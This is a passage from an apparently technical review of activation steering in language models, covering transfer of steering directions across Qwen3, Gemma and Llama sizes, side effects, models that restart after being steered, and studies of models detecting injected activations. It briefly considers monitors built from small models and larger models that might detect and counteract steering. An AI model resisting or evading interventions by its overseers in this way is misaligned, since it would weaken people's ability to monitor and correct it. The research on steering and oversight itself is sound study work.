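*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes. It transfers a direction from Qwen3-1.7B into the 8B, 30B and 235B models of the same family. The direction shortens the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. This is a habit rather than a value, although it involves the model's readiness to check its own work, which is close to a value.

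Vitenko built the direction with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models trained on the activity at one layer of a third model. The first model writes a description of the activity, and the second rebuilds the activity from the description. In a single solution to a competition problem, Vitenko found 35 places where Qwen3-1.7B was about to produce words of doubt, such as "Wait". At each place, Vitenko edited the description to predict the next step of the solution instead, rebuilt the activity from both versions, and took the difference between the two results. The steering direction is the average of the 35 differences.

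During reasoning, the method adds this direction at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens, at a dose α measured as a fraction of the stream's length. For the larger models, Vitenko transferred the direction using only the matrix and placed it at about the same relative depth, roughly 70%. The table gives results on 400 standard math questions and 128 harder competition problems, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

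| Qwen3 model | Dose α | Tokens saved, standard | Accuracy change, standard | Tokens saved, hard | Accuracy change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | 11.6% | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The carried direction shortens the reasoning in all four models. The map alone doesn't cause this, because answers became 3.5% to 7.2% longer when Vitenko sent random directions through the same maps. The carried direction also reduced token use more than a difference-in-means vector built in the larger model, which reduced it by 26.7% in the 8B model and 25.9% in the 30B.

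The nearly equal savings are less informative, because Vitenko tuned the dose to produce them. For each larger model, Vitenko considered only doses that kept accuracy within a point of normal on practice questions without making too many answers hit the length limit, then chose the one whose saving came closest to the small model's. The 235B model got twice the dose of the 30B. The results show that the same direction can produce a similar saving at every size, but not that the models are equally sensitive to it. Comparing their sensitivity would require the saving of all four models at a common dose, or each model's full curve of saving against dose.

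The side effects of steering also differ between models. At its chosen dose, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at the hard problems. The 235B model reached the length limit in 39% of attempts when the dose rose to 2. All four models lost accuracy on the hard problems. The 8B model lost clearly less than the 1.7B, but the differences between the 1.7B and the two largest models, the 30B and 235B, could be due to chance. The three larger models scored 98% to 99% on the standard questions before steering, so those questions are a weak test of whether steering harms their reasoning.

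The small model's descriptions carried over less well than its direction. Vitenko translated states of the 8B and 30B models into the small model's coordinates, had the small model's autoencoder describe them in text and rebuild them from that text, and translated the result back. On a scale where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the rebuilt states scored 0.33 and 0.39, compared with 0.63 for the small model's own. The maps without the text step scored 0.58 and 0.69, so most of the loss happens in the text step.

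Vitenko then checked whether the descriptions captured anything particular to the larger model. At about 960 paragraph breaks, the small model and a larger one had been given the same text but differed in how likely they were to start doubting. The differences between their descriptions correlated only weakly with this gap (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.19). The descriptions mostly reflected the text that both models had been given. A monitor taken from a small model could likewise detect that a conversation is about deception but fail to predict what the larger model is about to do.

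### The same direction with a different response

Even if the map is perfect, the larger model may respond differently to the direction. Let B(h) be the behavior of interest, such as the logit difference between an honest and a dishonest answer, written as a function of the stream at one layer. For a small push, the change in behavior is approximately

B(h + αv) − B(h) ≈ α(g·v),

where g lists how sensitive the behavior is to each coordinate of the stream. All the later layers contribute to g, which depends on the same quantity that Shafran and Geva summarize in their matrix J.

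Suppose two models have streams of the same length and a perfect map between them, so that v = (1, 0) is the honesty direction in both. The sensitivities are g = (0.8, 0.1) in the first model and g = (0.1, 0.8) in the second. Steering at α = 1 then changes the behavior by 0.8 in the first model and by 0.1 in the second, an eightfold difference even though the directions match exactly.

Models of different widths work the same way. A push v in the small model has the effect g_small·v, and the carried push has the effect g_large·(Av), which equals (Aᵀg_large)·v, where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. Ignoring any rescaling of the carried vector, the two effects agree for every push only if

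g_small = Aᵀg_large.

Fitting the map determines A but does not use either sensitivity. A researcher could check this condition before steering, because computing g takes one backward pass through a model, the same calculation used in training. None of these transfer studies reports doing so.

The example is deliberately extreme. Both models learned to predict similar text, so information that helps one will usually help the other, and the later layers of both are likely to respond to it. The results from Gemma and Qwen3 suggest that sensitivities often agree well enough for a carried vector to work. But Chen and colleagues found a mismatch when they fed the 2B model's translated stream into the later layers of the 9B model. The combination predicted text worse than the 2B model alone, with a loss of 3.28 compared with 2.52 (lower is better). Translating the stream to the 9B model's coordinates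 and back again left the 2B model's loss almost unchanged, at 2.53. The translation therefore preserved the information, but the 9B model's later layers couldn't use it as well as the 2B model's own later layers could.

Chen and colleagues also followed a single feature from GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium. In the small model, the feature makes a later attention head attend to the first token, which effectively switches the head off. In the larger model, it did the same to a head but also had the opposite effect of activating attention, which they could not explain.

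The approximation assumes a small push and a fixed g. In a real network, g depends on the input, because some later components respond only under certain conditions. Suppose a push raises honesty by 1, but only when the model recognizes that the user is asking for a fact. If that happens on 90% of test prompts in a small model and 30% in a large one, the average effect would be 0.9 in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. The push would also be less reliable in the large model, where it would do nothing on 70% of prompts.

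Redundancy can hide a direction's influence in a similar way. If the later layers respond to the larger of two copies of a value, and the copies are 3 and 6, raising the first from 3 to 5 has no effect. A small model with only the first copy would respond to the full increase. Self-repair also makes g·v smaller without affecting how well the directions match.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple version of the approximation in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They assumed that only the part of a push along the difference in means affects behavior, and used this to predict how strongly 14 directions would steer each model toward true answers or positive sentiment. The predicted and measured effects correlated at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six cases. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In Qwen, one direction steered sentiment 1.51 times as strongly as the difference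 in means, against a prediction of 1.19, so the rest of the push also had an effect. Their pushes were at most about a tenth of the stream's length. There is little reason to expect the approximation to hold at Vitenko's doses, where the push is about as long as the stream.

### Reading carries over better than steering

Sadeghi and Becker also carried both probes and steering vectors between their three models. The two need different rules. A probe turns a state into a score, w·h, so to use model A's probe on model B, a researcher translates B's state back into A's coordinates first. If the matrix of that reverse map is M, then

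w·(Mh) = (Mᵀw)·h,

and the carried probe is Mᵀw. (The offset only shifts every score by the same amount.) Using the wrong rule ruins the comparison. When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma as if they were steering vectors, the probes did little better than chance. A study that made this mistake would report a mismatch between models that really agree.

With the right rules, carried probes for truth and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, and kept less than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the native probes scored close to perfect, and a score that high barely falls even when a probe loses much of its separation. On a scale that doesn't saturate, carried probes kept 65% to 79%, and steering kept less in 9 of the 12 comparisons.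 The maps' poor fit on the relevant texts may explain some of the remaining gap. Still, in these models the working definition's first condition, that similar inputs activate the representation, seems easier to meet than the third, that adding it shifts behavior by a similar amount.

These results compare model families rather than sizes, and the 12 comparisons aren't independent because they all involve the same three models. Truth and sentiment are properties of the text, which every model reads, while Vitenko asked what a particular larger model was about to do. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with Vitenko's finding that the descriptions carried over worse than the steering direction.

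A poorly matched direction can also have a strong effect. Two sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosine similarities of only −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they steered sentiment with 72% and 70% of its effect. Under the formula, if g is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 5) and (1, −5) both raise the behavior by 1, although their similarity is −0.92. Most of the length of Gemma's own vector seems to lie along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Cosine similarity alone therefore doesn't establish whether two directions have the same causal role.

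### Similarity and transfer within a single model

Raj directly tested how well the similarity between directions predicts their effects. The experiment used the same four models and seven behaviors as Raj's search for the best layers and strengths. It compared different behaviors within each model, not the same behavior across model sizes.

For each pair of behaviors, Raj measured the cosine similarity of their vectors, steered with the first vector, and recorded the change in the second behavior. Seven behaviors make 42 ordered pairs, and testing each pair at seven depths in four models gives 1,176 measurements. Raj always scaled the steering vector to 20% of the stream's typical length, so differences in steering strength can't explain the results.

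The rank correlation between similarity and transfer averaged 0.29 across the four models, ranging from 0.21 to 0.37, and shuffling the behavior labels almost never produced an average that high. So if two vectors point in similar directions, steering with one is somewhat more likely to increase the other behavior. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only magnitudes, the correlation was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. How strongly two vectors were aligned or opposed barely predicted how far steering with one would move the other behavior.

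The first-order formula helps explain this. Steering with v₁ changes behavior 2 by about α(g₂·v₁), where g₂ is the model's sensitivity for behavior 2, whereas the similarity depends on v₂·v₁. The two agree only if g₂ points along v₂. Similarity is also symmetric, so it can't predict transfer that is stronger one way than the other. For example, steering toward refusal could reduce sycophancy by 5 points while steering toward sycophancy left refusal unchanged.

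Depth mattered more. The average size of the transfer was about 3.6 percentage points at 0.42 of the way through the models, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other six depths. Many of these changes are tiny, and some test sets had fewer than 100 questions, so measurement error probably lowers the correlations somewhat. The relationship could be stronger with more questions, but it would have to be much stronger for similarity to replace an experiment.

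The two directions in Raj's comparison at least share the same later layers. A small and a large model have different later layers, so there is even less reason to expect similar directions to have similar effects across sizes.

### Controls matched by disturbance

A carried vector could also appear to work just because it disturbs the model. Raj's controls address this for vectors built in the same model, in the 109 settings that the earlier search had selected.

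One control uses random directions of the same length as the learned ones, but these may disturb the output less, which would make the comparison unfair. Raj therefore added a control matched by output disturbance. For each steering vector, Raj used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much it changed the model's next-word predictions on 48 prompts about the other six behaviors. Raj then scaled random directions until they changed those predictions by the same amount, to within 10%. This succeeded for about 95% of the directions.

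The steering vectors produced an average gain of 12.4 percentage points. The disturbance-matched directions produced a gain of only 1.4 points in Llama 2 and 0.1 or less in the other three models, so nearly all of the effect comes from the learned direction.

A third control kept the real examples but randomly swapped the two answers in about half of the pairs before averaging. The effects of these vectors averaged near zero but varied more from one vector to the next. In Llama 3.1, the real vector beat nearly all of its 20 shuffled versions in 53% of settings, while it beat nearly all of the disturbance-matched directions in 84%. Differences between real activations are evidently harder to beat than random directions, as Lee also found. A study of carried vectors could send shuffled vectors through the same map, which would test the map and the direction together.

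### From multiple choice to free text

Raj's limits on side effects held up less well on new questions than the behavioral effects did. With exam losses limited to one point, only 9 of the 24 settings that steered behavior kept their effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did.

Even with the three-point limit, steering worsened performance on other tests. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on grade-school math problems fell by 10 points. The math test had just 64 problems, so only 14 of the 56 declines were clear individually.

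Steering also carried over unevenly to written answers. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors. Another language model, which wasn't told which answers came from steered models, scored the answers from 0 to 4. The table gives the average scores across the four models.

| Behavior | Steered against | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
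| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy rose when Raj steered toward it and fell when Raj steered against it. Steering against refusal lowered it, but steering toward it didn't raise it. Hallucination increased slightly in both directions, which looks more like a general disturbance than control over the behavior. Raj dropped 12 of the 288 sets of answers because some steered versions of Llama 3.1 never finished their answers. Raj didn't check the scores against human judgments.

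A change of topic weakened the effect as well. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 cases and was statistically clear in 9. Where the vector had worked on its original topic, the median case kept a little under half of that effect on the new topic.

The multiple-choice and free-text tests used the same vector, model and strength, and differed only in the task. In the formula, v stayed fixed while g changed with the input and the behavior measured. Moving a direction to a larger model also changes the later layers, so a match on multiple-choice questions, such as the one between the two Gemma models, is weak evidence of how the larger model will behave in conversation.

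## Larger models that recover from steering

When a model writes a long reply instead of picking a multiple-choice answer, it has time to undo the effect of steering on its opening sentences. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes breaks off a steered answer, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the question while the steering is still on. They call this endogenous steering resistance. Of the five models they tested, only the largest did it at all often, so recovery might make steering look weaker in larger models. The experiments steered models toward irrelevant topics rather than values.

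### Restarts in five Llama and Gemma models

The questions were 38 requests for simple explanations, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each answer, McKenzie and colleagues picked a sparse autoencoder feature unrelated to the question and added its direction to the residual stream at one layer, at every token the model wrote. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B toward body positions while asking it how to calculate probability. The model began by describing standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 out of 100, and the second scored 75, losing points for a stray reference to Snell's law of optics.

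Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored the answers. It counted a new attempt only where the answering model explicitly wrote that it was starting over. McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts would average about 30. Without steering, the models averaged 88 to 92.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 answers. The last attempt beat the first in about half of those cases, or 3.8% of all answers. The other models, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved after restarting in less than 1%. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering, so the steering causes the restarts. When steered with vectors built from random Wikipedia articles, the 70B model restarted and improved at a similar rate (3.6%), so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder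 features.

The rate depends on the steering strength. When McKenzie and colleagues used one strength for every feature, the share of answers that restarted and improved peaked at only 1.0% in the same 70B model. Weak steering leaves nothing to correct, and strong steering produces gibberish. Matching the models' average scores doesn't fully solve this problem, because most first attempts were either largely on topic or completely derailed. A model can average 30 by scoring 90 on a third of its answers and 0 on the rest, or by scoring 30 on all of them, and the number of answers left to correct differs between the two cases.

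McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of size, architecture and training. The two Llama models come from different releases, and Gemma comes from another company. The 70B model was also steered earlier, 41% of the way through its layers, compared with 48% to 62% in the others. The researchers had moved the steering there from the layer where the autoencoder was trained, after seeing that the earlier layer gave clearer restarts. They suspect that steering earlier leaves more layers to correct the disturbance. If so, the smaller models had less opportunity to recover.

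The count also leaves out silent recovery, in which an answer gradually returns to the question without an explicit correction. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second scoring prompt that included gradual returns, but it failed a blind check. Answers that scored 8 or more out of 10 for recovery with this prompt received an average of 3.3 from a human. Smaller models may therefore recover as often as the 70B model, but with fewer explicit corrections in their answers.

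Even with a better judge, calibration could hide silent recovery. If a model returns to the question without saying so, its first attempt scores higher, and the procedure raises the steering strength until the average falls back to 30. The strength each model needed, as a fraction of its stream's length, would help show whether this happened, but the study doesn't put the strengths on a common scale.

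### What sets off a restart

A steered model might correct itself because something inside it detects the steering, or because it reads its own off-topic words. To test the second explanation, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and gave them to the same 70B model as the start of its own reply, with steering off. The model corrected itself in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the corrections improved the answer. On the same questions with steering on and no off-topic opening supplied, it corrected itself in 2% to 3% of answers, and only about half of the corrections improved the answer.

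Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart. Steering seems to make it harder for the model both to restart and to correct its answer. The comparison exaggerates the difference in restarts, however, because the off-topic openings had to be fairly long, which excluded questions where the steered model had corrected itself early.

If text triggers the restarts, larger models won't necessarily recover better. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted irrelevant passages into models' reasoning. Larger models were better at identifying these passages as unhelpful, but when the passages were short, the smallest model performed 1.3 times as well as the largest.

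Once a model has restarted, its new on-topic words could keep the rest of the answer on topic by themselves. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 episodes of self-correction in the 70B model, scoring the text under steering in three conditions:

| Text scored, with steering on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no on-topic opening | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening written without steering | 30.4 |
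| Text that followed a natural self-correction | 54.5 |

The supplied opening was as long as the text after the correction. It raised the score by about 22 points, just under half of the 46-point gain after a natural correction. The text already written therefore explains part of the recovery. The rest may come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or from processes inside the model that counteract the steering.

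Selection may also explain some of the remaining gap. The study defines an episode of resistance as a restart that improved the answer. If all 447 episodes met that definition, the third condition contains only successes, while the second includes every continuation. Some gap would then appear even if the two kinds of text were equally effective. Generating new continuations from the corrective text would remove this bias.

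McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to restarts. They found 26 candidates by comparing which features were active when answers were paired with the right question and when answers were shuffled among the questions. Removing all 26 during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. Removing random features that were equally active did not reduce either rate.

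With nearly 5,000 answers in each condition, the drop is too large to be chance, but three quarters of the restarts remained. It is also unclear what the features do. About half were more active on off-topic text, yet removing either those or the rest seemed to reduce recoveries on 20 new questions. That test was small, and when all 26 features were removed, successful recoveries fell from 12 of 239 answers to 9 of 238, a difference that could easily be chance.

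Instructions and training can change how often a model of a given size restarts. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the increases tended to be larger in larger models. Training the 8B model on artificial examples of self-correction also made it restart more often. In both cases, the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. Part of the difference between the 70B model and the others could therefore be how readily they write phrases like "wait, that's not right".

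### A small test on Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post from early 2026, describes a different way steering may fail in larger models. Its author had Claude test how easily the Gemma 3 models could be steered into a false answer. One question asked what kind of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the model's activity at the words "owl" and "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. As the steering strength increased, the test measured how many answers contained "owl" and how many of five simple Python problems the model still solved.

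The steering window is the range of strengths that produce the false answer without doing too much damage. It was narrower in larger models, and the largest models had none because they became incoherent before calling the bird an owl. The three smaller models showed the same pattern on two more questions, whose right answers were Canberra and Mercury.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one simple method and three questions, and each vector was built from a single pair of words. One failed Python problem changes the coding score by 20 points, and the count of the word "owl" includes answers that say the bird is not an owl.

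Well-known facts may also be harder to steer in a larger model because the correct answer starts further ahead. Suppose that steering at strength s lowers the score of "falcon" relative to "owl" by s in both a small and a large model, and that both become incoherent above s = 5. If "falcon" starts 2 ahead in the small model, steering can switch the answer to "owl" at strengths between 2 and 5. If it starts 8 ahead in the large model, the model becomes incoherent before the answer switches, even though the direction has the same effect at every strength in both models. The post's author similarly suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which makes a fact harder to override.

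In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used a broader test and found little difference between model sizes. They steered models toward a chosen wrong answer on 150 factual questions at six strengths. On average, the steering succeeded in 24.2% of trials with Qwen2.5-7B and 21.2% with Qwen2.5-32B, but these averages don't show whether the window narrowed. At the highest strength, 55% of the 32B model's answers were incoherent.

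Several readers of the blog post doubted that its result would hold for other methods. One argued that simple addition may push a larger model into states that never occur naturally, and that steering methods could become more sophisticated as models do. Another, using a method that works on the model's weights, reported no clear barrier in Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods deserve testing, but replied that relying on a constant supply of them is worse than having solved the problem.

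Another reader attributed the resistance to self-repair. That would be consistent with the model storing the fact redundantly. But in the Pythia models, self-repair declined with size on the one task tested, so for this explanation to hold, self-repair would have to behave differently for facts in Gemma.

### Detecting steering without resisting it

If larger models can detect that someone has altered their activations, they might use that information to counteract the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. The models sometimes did, and could name the injected concept.

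Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested whether the ability to detect an injected vector changes with model size. They found that a yes-or-no question doesn't work as a test in small models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the injected vector made "yes" more likely by the same amount whether the question was about injected thoughts or about the Moon being made of green cheese. They instead injected a vector at one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At the best layer and strength, the 1B Llama model did no better than chance (20%), while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B about 88%.

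The trend nearly disappears outside the best settings. In a version with ten sentences, where chance is 10%, accuracy averaged over layers and strengths was 9.6% for the 1B model, 14.4% for the 3B and 16.8% for the 8B. The steering strengths were also raw values that weren't scaled to each model.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no consistent order by model size. They also trained the models to detect steering, then tested whether this training protected them from the wrong-answer vectors. The table covers the two model families with more than one size.

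| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Wrong-answer steering succeeds, before | Wrong-answer steering succeeds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |

Before training, the smaller Llama model detected steering more often than the larger one, while the larger Qwen model detected it more often than the smaller one. Training made detection much more common, but it also made the models easier to steer into wrong answers. This is partly because the trained models stayed fluent at steering strengths where the original models produced garbled text, and their fluent answers were often wrong.

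Training can also give a model the ability to detect steering without changing its size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The version trained as an assistant made no false reports and detected some injections. In a 32B OLMo model, reliable detection first appeared after training that taught it to prefer the better of two answers.

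The models may be detecting anything unusual, rather than steering in particular. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added prompts that told the model it was obsessed with some concept, without altering its internal activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts too. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model they tested, almost never reported an intervention of any kind.

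### Scoring the next token and the whole reply

A direction can have its full effect on the next token and still have little effect on a long reply. A weak effect on the whole reply therefore doesn't show that the representation has lost its role. Suppose that a steered model that is on topic drifts off topic in the next paragraph with probability d, and that one that is off topic returns with probability r. Over a long reply, the share of off-topic paragraphs settles at

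d / (d + r).

A small model with d = 0.3 and r = 0.1 would spend 75% of its paragraphs off topic. In a larger model, the share might be 33% because it recovers more often (d = 0.3, r = 0.6) or because steering rarely moves it off topic (d = 0.05, r = 0.1). These two cases can't be told apart from a score for the whole reply. In the first case, the direction pushes the larger model off topic as often as the smaller one, and only the recovery rate has changed.

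Researchers can separate them by measuring both the next-token effect and the effect on the whole reply. To measure the first, they run a fixed text through the model with and without steering and compare the probabilities at each position. Because the text is the same in both runs, the model can't recover by writing something different. Vitenko used this kind of paired run on reasoning traces. To measure the second, researchers let the model write freely under steering and score each paragraph separately. If the next-token effect is similar in two models but the later paragraphs return to the question in only one, that model is recovering. If the next-token effect is weaker in one model, then its later layers respond less to the direction, or the steering strength or layer is wrong.

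In the fixed texts, off-topic words may be so unlikely after a correction that the same push barely changes their probability. Researchers should therefore compare the two models separately on on-topic text, off-topic text and text just after a correction. Even then, a next-token score can miss an internal response. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs in the middle layers of a 32B model that it had detected an injection, even when its answers did not reveal this.

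Steering doesn't always weaken over a long reply. Vitenko's direction for shortening reasoning removed 99% to 100% of detected expressions of doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. That direction also suppresses the words a model would use to announce a restart, so an explicit recovery would be unlikely.

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, found that steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. They tested two sizes each of Qwen3 and OLMo 3, up to 32B, and steered as little as the last token of the prompt before stopping. In one example, the model's reply began with "Sorry" and continued as a refusal with no further steering. Brief steering at the start could also determine how the model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Their experiments don't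 establish whether the effect persists in the model's internal state or through the words it has already written.

In these cases, the opening words of the reply reinforce the steering, since a refusal is a plausible reply to a harmful request. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, the opening words sometimes trigger a correction, since a list of body positions is not a plausible explanation of probability. The strength of the steering alone is therefore not enough to predict how a reply will end.

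The two stages also help interpret the earlier results. McKenzie and colleagues see their finding as consistent with the decline in Llama 2, although a model giving a one-letter answer has no chance to restart. Wu and colleagues scored only likely next words, so the effects they found in their largest models might not last through a long reply.

Recovery may be rarer for values than for the topics McKenzie and colleagues used. Where features had labels, they excluded the more abstract ones, because models struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal. A flattering answer, for example, stays on topic, so its text gives the model less reason to start again. McKenzie and colleagues list steering toward honesty-related concepts among the cases still to test.
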